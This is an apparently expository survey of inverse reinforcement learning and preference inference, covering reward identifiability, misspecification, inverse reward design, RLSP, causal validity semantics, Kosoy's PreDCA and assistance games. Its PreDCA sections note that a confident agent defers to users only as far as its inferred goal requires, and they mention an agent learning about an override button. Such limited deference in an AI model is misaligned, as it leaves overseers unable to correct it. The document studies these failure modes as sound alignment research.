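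The largest published application of IRL fits this description fairly well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Google Maps learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a 360-million-parameter model, and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. The road network changes little, and people asking for directions want much the same trade-offs as earlier travellers.

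Suppose the café shuts down, so that "go" leads to an empty end state, and a robot fetches Ana's coffee using the reward it learned earlier. Under her true reward, walking is worth 0 and instant coffee is worth 0.5, so the robot should make instant coffee. Under the shaped reward, walking is worth 4.5, so the robot walks to the closed café, as it also does under the logarithmic reward.

The robot here assigns a reward to each action in each state, so walking has a reward of 4.5 wherever it leads. The robot could also let the reward depend on the destination. But Ana has never walked to a closed café, so the robot could set the reward for doing so to 0, 4.5 or 400 and fit the record of her behaviour equally well.

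Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for the three most common models of human behaviour. A reward inferred from behaviour under one set of dynamics isn't guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under another, even if the two sets are almost identical. The same is true when the discount factor changes. For example, if the café has a potential of 50, the shaped rewards are 45 for walking and −49 for the coffee, and walking still scores 0.9. If the discount factor then rises from 0.9 to 0.91, walking scores 45 − 0.91 × 49 = 0.41, which is worse than instant coffee. Under Ana's true reward, the same rise makes walking slightly more attractive.

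### Pinning the reward down

The learner can work out much more about Ana's reward by watching her in a second environment. Suppose it sees her on mornings when she knows the café is closed. She drinks the instant coffee 92% of the time, which with β = 5 means that d − g = 0.5. Adding this to the earlier equation gives 0.9f = 0.9, so the good coffee is worth 1. This rules out the shaped reward of −4. The only remaining unknown is a constant added to both of her options at the desk, which can't affect her choice between them.

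But the new environment has to differ in a way that separates the candidates, so a hundred more mornings with the café open would add nothing. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an arrangement that tends to produce useful differences. An agent acts for a person in a series of tasks, and whenever it surprises her by doing worse than she would have, she demonstrates what she wanted. The demonstrations therefore come from tasks where the agent's current guess led to a mistake. An assistant that can also ask questions, or act and watch her reaction, has still more evidence.

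Another solution is to specify some of the rewards instead of inferring them all from behaviour. Economists do this in dynamic discrete choice, their version of the same inference problem. They often want to predict behaviour under rules that nobody has tried, so they can't ignore the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high and varied little. The researchers estimated what Danish drivers wanted, then used the estimates to predict what would happen if the government cut the tax and charged more for petrol.

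Economists commonly use an anchor action, an action whose reward the researcher already knows in every state. Suppose Ana can also leave the café without buying anything, and the learner knows that this is worth 0 to her. The shaped reward for leaving is −5, because leaving forfeits the café's potential. Since the true reward is 0, the café's potential must be 0. If the learner also knows that instant coffee is worth 0.5, it can work out the desk's potential in the same way, and then all the true rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the method to other kinds of outside knowledge, such as the average reward over a state's actions.

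An anchor always produces a unique reward function, but how accurate that function is depends on how accurate the anchor is. If a researcher sets the reward for doing nothing to 0 merely by convention, the resulting function may wrongly predict what happens when the café closes, and the researcher could not detect the mistake from the data.

Assumptions about the reward's general form are less demanding. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) note that someone who moves from one place to another may like the second or dislike the first. They let rewards vary over time, which makes the ambiguity worse, and narrow the candidates by assuming that the reward either rarely changes or depends on only a few features. Their algorithm for the first case finds a reward that changes as few times as the behaviour allows. Whether that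 is the person's own reward depends on whether her wants are that stable.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

So far the learner has known how Ana turns her wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that has to work this out too. They model it as a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, bias and confusion. The learner knows Ana's policy π perfectly and must find a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π.

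Many very different pairs do this:

| Ana's planner | Ana's reward | What a machine maximising this reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well | Good coffee 1, instant 0.5 | Fetches good coffee |
| Acts the same way whatever she wants | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others | Copies her |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others | Avoids whatever she does |
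| Plans well, but for the opposite of what she wants | Good coffee −1, instant −0.5 | Makes instant coffee |

Every possible reward has some planner that would turn it into Ana's behaviour. The learner is therefore in the same position as Everitt and colleagues' agent, and their no-free-lunch theorem applies to it too.

Watching Ana in more environments doesn't solve this problem. Observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics would remove the ambiguity in the previous examples, except for a constant and a choice of scale. But the last row of the table would still fit as well as the first, because a person who wants the opposite of what Ana wants, and plans well for the opposite of her own wants, acts like Ana in every environment. For example, when the café closes and Ana switches to instant coffee, both rows predict the switch.

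Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit, so Armstrong and Mindermann test whether that would work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits gives the policy, so the shortest program for such a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows come close to this minimum, since each needs only the policy and a few short instructions, such as "ignore the reward and do this". The pair in the last row adds only two minus signs to the pair in the first.

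The shortest program for Ana's policy might well work by applying her real planner to her real reward. In the second row, that whole program would then count as the planner, paired with a reward of zero. The program would still contain her real reward as an intermediate step, but a preference for short programs gives the learner no reason to pick out that step as the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the odd ones, and they support this with evidence that human bias is intricate. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to specify such effects in detail. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person's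 view can change with the order of the questions. If the conjecture is right, the intended pair contains information that the policy doesn't. Even if it is wrong, the reversed reward remains a problem, because it depends only on the two minus signs.

Yet people work out each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they include ideas about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and what people are likely to want. Fairly weak assumptions would rule out most rows of the table. If people do better than chance at getting what they want, the fourth and fifth rows are ruled out. If Ana would have acted differently if she had wanted something else, so is the second. The third is ruled out if people plan ahead and care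 mostly about results rather than their own movements. No observation of Ana could confirm these assumptions, since every row predicts exactly what she does.

Such assumptions exclude the absurd cases but leave many plausible ones. Ana might walk to the café out of habit even though she would prefer to save the time. To separate habit from preference, a learner needs a more detailed model of the human. Some researchers write particular biases into the model, such as a tendency to overvalue the near future, and infer their strength along with the preferences. Others try to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but they ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate. Researchers who learn how someone plans by giving her tasks with known rewards also have to assume that she plans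 the same way when pursuing her own goals.

A more ambitious idea is to treat biases as efficient shortcuts for a mind with limited time, suited to the conditions in which humans evolved. That could provide a principled planner without requiring a catalogue of human errors. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard to carry out, and they object that it depends on human goals being roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

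### A human model that is slightly wrong

Any human model the designers choose will be wrong in some details. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much these errors matter. A learner assumes that people behave according to a model f, but the person behaves according to g. If her true reward is R*, the learner sees the behaviour g(R*) and infers a reward R_h for which f(R_h) matches it. They measure the distance between R_h and R* on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

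An error in β is harmless if it is the same for all of Ana's choices. If the learner believes that β is 10 when it is really 5, it will conclude that her two options differ in reward by 0.2 instead of 0.4. It makes the same mistake about everything else she does, so all her rewards shrink by half and their order stays the same.

An error in the discount factor is far worse. However small the error, the learner cannot guarantee that the reward it infers will be less than 0.5 from the true one, and at that distance two rewards are nearly unrelated. For example, a man's true rewards might be 45 for a night out, −49 for the morning after, and 0.5 for staying at home. With a discount factor of 0.9, the night out is worth 0.9 in total, so he goes. A learner that assumes 0.91 calculates a total of 0.41, concludes that someone with these rewards would stay at home, and so wrongly rules them out.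 Psychologists' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so nobody could set the factor to within a hundredth. Many studies also suggest that people don't discount at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate prove a matching result for a learner that is slightly wrong about the environment's dynamics.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the inferred preferences. Suppose two people both have β = 5, but one prefers the café by 0.001 and the other prefers instant coffee by 0.001. They walk to the café on about 50.1% and 49.9% of mornings, respectively. A learner would need to observe hundreds of thousands of mornings to tell them apart, even though their preferences are exact opposites and the distance between them is 1.

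This last result is less serious than it sounds, because the distance ignores the size of rewards. A robot that confused the two people would reduce each person's reward by only 0.001 a morning. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and a weaker one might allow some guarantees. The discount result is also about worst cases, and the example needs two large rewards that almost cancel. Designers could exclude such rewards from the candidates, but they would then misread the man with the hangover. In an empirical comparison of human models by Chan and colleagues (2021), which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved. Better models of human psychology therefore seem to help in practice, though nobody can say in advance how accurate they need to be.

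### Preferences, beliefs and people who are still learning

Suppose the learner sees Ana walk to the café on a day when it is closed. If she knew it was closed, she must enjoy the walk, but if she didn't, she wanted coffee. To infer her preferences from her actions, the learner needs to know what she believed.

De Font-Reaulx describes a shopper, Ben, who takes a tin of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the tin. Bayesian models of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, assign probabilities jointly to what Ben wants and what he believes. Suppose earlier evidence puts the chance that Ben wants anchovies at 2%, and shoppers who want tuna take the wrong tin 5% of the time. The probability that he wants tuna and took anchovies by mistake is then about 0.98 × 0.05, or 4.9%, against 2% that he wants anchovies, so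 a mistake is more than twice as likely. This inference depends on the earlier evidence about Ben, because his choice of tin is consistent with both explanations.

People also want some things only because they believe those things will help them get something else. De Font-Reaulx's second character, Miriam, gets a flu vaccination, and a simple IRL system might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. In fact she wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine will help. If flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, being vaccinated is worth 6. If a new strain makes the vaccine useless, vaccination is worth nothing, but a system that had attached the reward to the vaccination itself would keep booking appointments. A learner with a model of Miriam's beliefs could avoid this error, which is the same one as in the closed café example, and could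 predict attitudes she has never had occasion to show. But no model of a person's mind can settle whether a machine should help someone get cigarettes when he wants to smoke only because he wrongly believes it to be harmless.

Knowing someone's objective isn't always enough to predict what she will do, either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study what an observer can predict about an agent's behaviour in a new setting. They assume that the observer has seen the agent's decisions and their results in one setting, including how well each result served the agent's goal, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in that setting.

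Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the observed population, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Doctors then start giving everyone a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. The AI might have learned either of two causal models, which agree about everything in the original data. Under the first model, treatment 1 would now work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Under the second, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so it would choose treatment 0.

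An observer can at least rule out a decision when its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. Only 40% of the original patients already had the new blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, so its success rate would be 40% if it failed for everyone else. Treatment 0 worked for half of them, so its success rate would be 80% if it worked for everyone else. The two treatments' ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either. If nearly all the patients had already had the new blood pressure, less would be unknown and the observer might be able to rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever this comparison fails to rule out a decision, some causal model consistent with the data would lead the agent to take it. Behaviour is therefore a better guide to a new setting when the old one already contained many similar cases.

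People may also not yet know what they like. Someone new to a film service tries documentaries and comedies before discovering she prefers thrillers. An observer who models her as having fixed preferences and constant noise would treat those early experiments as evidence of her taste. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, work out what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning her own preferences.

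Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the viewer is a no-regret learner, which means that her average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then predict her best option well just by assuming that it is whatever she chose last. But it can't work out how much she likes the alternatives, such as whether a viewer who has settled on thrillers likes comedies almost as much or far less. The researchers prove that any method of inferring the full reward will, for some no-regret learner, stay wrong by a fixed amount on average, however long the observer watches.

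The observer has a better chance of working out what the viewer likes if her choices stay noisy. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimate of what she likes, and the estimate converges on the truth. The observer can then count how often she has chosen each genre and work backwards to the rewards, as with Ana's 88%. If she watches thrillers twice as often as comedies and β is 1, thrillers are worth about 0.69 more to her. Her early experiments matter less as the record grows. The observer needs to know β and the sum of the rewards across all the genres. The method works only because she still sometimes chooses comedies after learning that she prefers thrillers.

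## Inferring the goal from a designer's reward, an arranged room and the agent's own makers

A machine learns that Ana prefers the café by watching her choose. It can also examine the results of people's choices later, such as a reward function in a program, a room that suits the people who live there, or the machine itself. In several proposals, an agent works backwards from such results to what the people wanted. The agent needs a model of how the results came about, and a wrong model can lead it to the wrong goal.

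### A reward written for a world without lava

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so she tests her reward function on maps with just those two terrains and is happy with how the robot drives. The robot then encounters lava. Her reward function gives lava a weight of 0, so a robot that took the function literally would drive straight across it.

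Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot treat the written reward, which they call the proxy, as evidence about what the engineer wants. They assume that the better a proxy makes the robot behave in the training environment, judged by what she really wants, the more likely she is to write it. Let w be a candidate for what she wants, and let V(proxy, w) be the average value, according to w, of what the robot would do in training if it optimised the proxy. Then

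P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V(proxy, w)) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the candidate's prior probability and β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. The normaliser Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × V) over all the proxies she could have written.

A small example shows why the robot needs the normaliser. The training map has a dirt route of 8 steps and a short cut of 5 steps, 4 of them on grass, and each step costs one point. The engineer could write a proxy that penalises grass, which sends the robot along the dirt, or one that ignores grass, which sends it through the short cut. She writes the first. With β = 1, the robot compares two candidates:

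| What she might want | Value of dirt route | Value of short cut | Chance that she penalises grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each grass tile costs 2 points | −8 | −13 | 99.3% |
| Grass doesn't matter | −8 | −5 | 4.7% |

Both candidates give the dirt route the same value, so exp(β × V) alone can't distinguish them. The normaliser can, because it also includes the proxy she didn't write. If grass didn't matter to her, that other proxy would have served her better and she would probably have chosen it. Starting from equal odds, the robot becomes about 95% confident that she minds the grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

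No route in training touches lava, so a candidate that gives lava a weight of 0 and one that gives it −10 have the same V and the same Z, and their relative odds don't change. If those odds are equal, a path that crosses two lava tiles to save three steps is worth either 3 or 3 − 20 = −17. The average is −7, so the robot goes around the lava.

In this case averaging is enough. But if the robot had started with only a 10% probability on the −10 weight, the path's average value would be 3 − 2 = 1 and the robot would drive over the lava. Planning on the average ignores how uncertain the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of candidates from the posterior and have the robot plan for the worst of them. As long as the sample includes the −10 weight, the path's worst-case value is −17 and the robot goes around the lava.

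Planning for the worst case also needs a point of comparison, because rewards are only meaningful relative to each other. If every candidate reward function gives standing still a reward of zero, a very uncertain robot will stand still. In early trials, the robot did best when its point of comparison was its average behaviour in training, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

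The main experiments took place in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that inferred the reward and planned cautiously entered lava in far fewer runs than robots that optimised the proxy literally. In one version, two sensors agreed about all the terrain in training, but lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot had no reason to trust one sensor over the other, so it drove to a target that both recognised.

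In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava. Each tile produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the simulated designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because many rewards that penalised lava's unusual readings would have worked just as well in training. All the methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label tiles as dirt, grass or target and then attached rewards to the labels. The classifier was quite likely to label at least one lava tile "target".

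### Tests that nobody watched

The robot has to know which situations the engineer considered. Suppose a program generated her training maps and some of them contained the lava short cut, but she never looked at those runs. The robot assumes that she did. It calculates that she would choose a weight of 0 over −10 with a probability of 95% if lava were harmless, but only about once in 24 million times if each tile of it lost the robot 10 points. Her choice of 0 would then move the robot from equal odds to 23 million to one in favour of harmless lava, because of its mistaken assumption.

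Even when the robot knows exactly what the engineer tested, its caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the main fix to be asking the designer further questions. They also acknowledge that they treat designers' errors as independent, whereas real designers may overlook the same things. The robot's candidate rewards must also include one close to the true reward. If its only features were the red, green and blue values of each tile, probably no weighting of them would express what the engineer wants.

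One follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), has the designer write a separate reward for each of several training environments, and the robot treats these rewards as observations of one true reward. If one environment contains lava and the designer pays attention to it, the robot learns what she thinks of lava. Another follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps a single training environment but notes that the possible true rewards need not match the possible proxies, so the robot can consider a lava penalty that the designer had no way to write.

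### An unbroken vase

Designers easily forget to mention things that are already the way people want them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, describe Alice, who tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to add that it shouldn't knock over the vase on the way. The vase is intact even though it is in the middle of the room, where people walk. If Alice didn't care about it, somebody would probably have broken it by now.

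Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she doesn't care about the vase, each crossing has a 50% chance of breaking it, and if she does, the chance is 1%. The vase has about a 0.1% chance of surviving all ten crossings if she doesn't care and a 90% chance if she does, so an intact vase favours the hypothesis that she cares by more than 900 to one. After a single crossing, the ratio would be only about two to one.

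The robot has not seen any of these crossings, so it has to consider every past that could have led to the present room:

P(room now | θ) = Σ P(past, room now | θ)

The sum is over all sequences of states and actions that end in the room's current state, and θ is a candidate for Alice's reward. The method assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, like Ana, and searches for the θ that makes the current state most probable. Shah and colleagues call this method Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified, with a weight that sets the balance between them.

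They compared RLSP with a robot that followed its instructions literally and with two others that were also penalized for side effects. One was penalized for any change to the room's features, and the other for making future states harder to reach.

| Situation | Literal robot | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
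| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the instructions mention this | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the instructions don't mention this | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
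| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot penalized for change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. RLSP gave the train's position no weight, because no preference about it would help explain the state of the room. In the battery case, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries around, an explanation that fits the evidence almost as well.

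In the last row, Alice's shortest route never went near the vase, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. When the robot did not know where she had started, it avoided the vase because it considered pasts in which she would have had to walk around it. Not knowing her starting point helped only because the robot credited Alice with care she had never needed to take.

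### Who arranged the room, and for how long

RLSP can infer preferences only about things that people had the opportunity and ability to change. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer this preference. Shah and colleagues think this hardly matters for household robots but could matter for more capable systems. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) adds the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that overlooked his lack of time would conclude that he likes the mess.

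A shared room is harder still to interpret, since its state is a compromise. If one person keeps opening the window and another keeps closing it, a half-open window may be what neither wants. Both versions of the method assume that one person arranged everything.

The robot also needs to know how long people have been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because Alice's few actions could have served many goals. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, but underestimates how much she wants things done. For example, if it sees two apples in the basket and assumes she had a hundred steps, it infers that she hardly cares about apples, since she could have picked many more.

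The robot assumes that Alice was pursuing her goals when she arranged the room, so it is very likely to infer that the present room is the best one possible. Without instructions, it would then often do nothing. Its instructions usually require some change, so somebody has to choose how much weight to give them against the inferred goals. Shah and colleagues tuned that weight for every method they tested. They suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about conflicts and ask what she wants.

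Adding up every possible past is feasible only in a tiny world. For larger ones, Lindner and colleagues train neural networks to simulate backwards from the present state, predicting what the person probably did at each earlier step. The method then simulates forwards from the earlier state, using its current guess about the reward, and adjusts the guess to make the two simulations agree. If the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken, the forward simulation breaks the vase while the backward one contains an intact vase, so the method raises the reward for an intact vase.

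The system can't also learn which features matter from a single snapshot. If it were free to choose any features, it might learn a reward of 1 for exactly the observed state and 0 for every other state. Lindner and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to learn features from other data, mostly random movement.

They tested the method on simulated bodies, using snapshots taken while a trained controller performed a task. A two-legged "cheetah" trained on the true reward scored 13,236 for running forwards. The backward-simulation method scored 4,591 from one snapshot and 6,917 from ten, while a much simpler method, which rewarded similarity to the average snapshot, scored 6,466 and 6,245. The simpler method did far better at running backwards, scoring 12,443 from one snapshot against 5,730 for backward simulation. A snapshot includes the speed of each joint, so one taken while the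 cheetah is running already contains most of the information about the goal.

Simulating the past helped more when the goal was less obvious. Given one snapshot of a balanced pendulum, the simulation method scored 303 out of 1,000, while the similarity method scored 6. It also learned from one snapshot to balance the cheetah on its front leg, which the similarity method failed to do. But the backward networks were hard to train, and their errors accumulated so fast that the balancing experiments looked back at most ten steps, while a household robot would have to account for years.

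### Goals as effects of the programmers' intentions

An AI system is itself something that people made for a purpose. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI*, proposed that an AI should regard its own goals as the end of a causal chain:

programmers' intentions → keystrokes → code and stated goals → the AI's behaviour

Yudkowsky called this approach causal validity semantics. If someone means to type "friendly" and a stray "q" turns it into "frqendly", they usually delete the "q" because it wasn't part of the plan. He wanted an AI to respond the same way to a bug in its goal system, a random bit flip in memory, or a design that fails to do what the programmers imagined, treating each as an "extraneous cause" that came between the intention and the result. Even if the programmers decided that they should never have given the AI causal validity semantics, it would ideally agree and rewrite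 itself.

He suggested teaching the idea with typing errors. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects it, and explains that the first version was a slip of the finger. The AI should conclude that her intention is what matters. In the strawberry case, User2's slips pushed the learner towards the button, because only the button explained them. Here the correction marks the slip as a mistake, but the correction also arrives as keystrokes. An AI that already cared about keystrokes could learn that later ones cancel earlier ones, much as Cohen's agent could add a clause about the override button to its model.

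So the proposal assumes that the AI already looks beyond the signal to the person who sent it. Yudkowsky admits that the causal link between people and an AI doesn't prove that the AI should follow human purposes. But the link is the only candidate for the source of the AI's purpose, and a rival purpose would need its own origin. This would reassure an AI that was already asking where its purpose came from, but it wouldn't give an AI that wasn't asking a reason to start.

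The AI must also decide which causes of its goals count, since their complete causal history includes the project's funders, the Sun and natural selection. Yudkowsky used the rule that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes", which he thought was powerful but probably flawed. No valid causes existed before life on Earth, so anything valid now must ultimately have come from something invalid. Applied strictly, the rule would invalidate every goal and any reason for applying the rule itself. His provisional answer was to have the AI judge its principles against one another as a whole, without any final foundation.

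The programmers' intentions may themselves be wrong. Yudkowsky imagines a rule that people whose surnames end in "p" count for half as much as everyone else. If the rule entered the code by accident, the AI can trace it to an error and remove it. If a programmer sincerely believed in it, the AI needs some standard for rejecting his belief. Yudkowsky proposed looking past each person's opinions to the dispositions that nearly all humans share. If everyone's dispositions were combined, selfish preferences would mostly cancel out because each favours a different person, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other. It isn't clear that this separates good from bad neatly, since a taste for revenge is also widespread and one person's doesn't obviously cancel another's.

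In April 2001 Yudkowsky called his conclusion "still very tentative", and he offered no algorithm or experiments. In a later message to the SL4 mailing list, *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, he explained that he had wanted a strategy that would work despite any errors he could imagine. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised the part of the theory that describes what a friendly AI should aim for.

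### Finding the agents behind the program

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, has tried to define precisely what it means for an AI to identify its makers and adopt their goals. Her 2022 protocol, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), depends on a theory that she and Alexander Appel set out earlier in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. An ordinary agent's hypotheses predict what it will observe, but in this theory a hypothesis covers both the physical world and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations that world is running. An AI could then ask whether a given universe runs the AI's own program, and whether it also runs programs that behave like agents.

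The protocol has three stages:

1. Detection. Another agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have acted in a way that would have stopped the AI's program from ever running. An engineer who could have refused to start the program is a precursor.
2. Classification. The AI sorts the precursors into humans, animals, earlier AIs and anything else. It discards any hypothesis about the universe that contains a precursor of the last kind.
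3. Assistance. The AI infers the utility functions of the human precursors and pursues some combination of them.

The second stage guards against the risk that an AI ends up serving strangers because it thinks they set up a simulation to influence its decisions. Under that hypothesis, the AI is running in the simulation and the strangers are its precursors.

Having the AI detect its precursors has an advantage over using a reward signal or a button. An agent whose existence depends on the AI's actions can't be a precursor, so the AI can't create a more easily satisfied person and serve her instead. If it altered the existing humans, their earlier selves would still determine its goal.

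To infer a precursor's utility function, the protocol looks for a simple one that her behaviour serves unusually well:

score(U) = 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well on U as she does)

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U. If Ana's behaviour gets her good coffee far more reliably than random behaviour would, "good coffee" scores highly. A utility function that rewards everything equally scores badly, because every random policy does as well as she does. A utility function that rewards the opposite of what she wants also scores badly. It was one of the candidates that Armstrong and Mindermann could not exclude by simplicity alone.

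It is less clear how well the formula handles another of their candidates, the copying function, which rewards Ana for doing exactly what she does. Suppose the random policies toss a coin at each of her yes-or-no choices. Her real values take 1,000 bits to describe and, since she is imperfect, each choice adds 0.6 bits to their score. The copying function takes 10,000 bits to describe, but each choice adds a full bit, because a random policy has a one in two chance of matching her. The copying function overtakes her real values after 22,500 choices. The result changes if random policies with shorter programs are more likely. The policy that copies Ana then has a probability of about 2^−10,000, which cancels the gain. The inference therefore depends heavily on what the designers count as random behaviour.

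Kosoy's 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot reveal a utility function. But a reader commenting on the agenda asked whether one could change a utility function far from anything the optimal policy does without changing which policy is optimal. Kosoy agreed that this made one of her conjectures false as stated, and suggested repairs. Ana's closed café raises the same difficulty, since her behaviour when the café was open did not determine the value of walking to a closed one.

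### The wrong precursor

Anyone who could have prevented the AI's existence counts as a precursor, which might include every human who ever lived and some of their hominid ancestors. For an AI meant to serve one user, Kosoy suggests choosing the precursor in closest causal contact with it, whose actions quickly affect what the AI observes and who quickly observes what the AI does. But an earlier AI that launched the new one and monitored its output could be closer than any person, and then only the classifier would stop the new AI from adopting the earlier AI's objective.

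Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier, which would need knowledge from outside computer science. If the classifier mistook an earlier AI for a human, the agent would pursue that AI's goals with full competence. The agent would discard every true hypothesis if the classifier took humans for hostile simulators. People might not be able to correct such a mistake afterwards, because once the agent is confident that it has found its precursors, it defers to its users only as far as the inferred utility function requires. Kosoy lists this limited deference among the protocol's weaknesses.

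Detection can also miss the right agent. The test involves supposing that the engineer doesn't start the program. If a hypothesis specifies that she does, this supposition contradicts it, and the test has no meaningful result. To fix this, Kosoy suggests running the test on slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis, which leave open what the engineer does.

Even if the AI identifies the right precursor, it may infer the wrong values. In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, Martín Soto doubts that the protocol could separate what people value from their many systematic biases. If a whole civilisation shares a bias, the AI may mistake it for a consensus about values, with possibly awful results. Soto also explained the protocol for less mathematical readers in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (2022).

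The 2023 overview renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and described it as hypothetical. Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her research would lead to a solution, but wrote that most of the work remained to be done. She wants a mathematical proof that the design is safe under stated assumptions, so that people would only have to check whether the assumptions hold.

Work on the research programme continued in 2025 and 2026. Kosoy gauged interest in a mentorship programme in February 2025 and invited applications for mentorship through the research organisation PIBBSS in January 2026, according to notices on *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*. Brittany Gelb published two introductions to the underlying mathematics in 2025, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In a comment written after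 the renaming, Kosoy still called Physicalist Superimitation her best guess about how to build an aligned AI, but thought researchers would have to complete the theory of agents before they could be confident in any approach.

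## An assistant that does not know the goal: assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of cooperation between a person and an assistant. Both act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Ana, for example, walks to her café without considering what a watching robot might learn from it. If she knew the robot was trying to help her, she could show it where she keeps the spare coffee, let it try the machine, or stop it before it made a mistake.

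*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model to fix two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The first is that a robot that inferred Ana's reward function and adopted it as its own would aim to drink coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising Ana's reward, whatever it turns out to be. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes Ana acts as she would alone, and someone making coffee efficiently for herself is a poor teacher.

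### One reward, two players

At each step, the person and the assistant see the state of the world, s, and choose actions a_H and a_R. Both then receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The parameter θ describes what the person wants, such as how much she values good coffee over instant. She knows θ, while the assistant has only a belief b(θ), a probability for each possible value. When she acts, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

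new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a_H | s, θ)

The last factor is the human model, the assistant's assumption about what a person with each θ would do.

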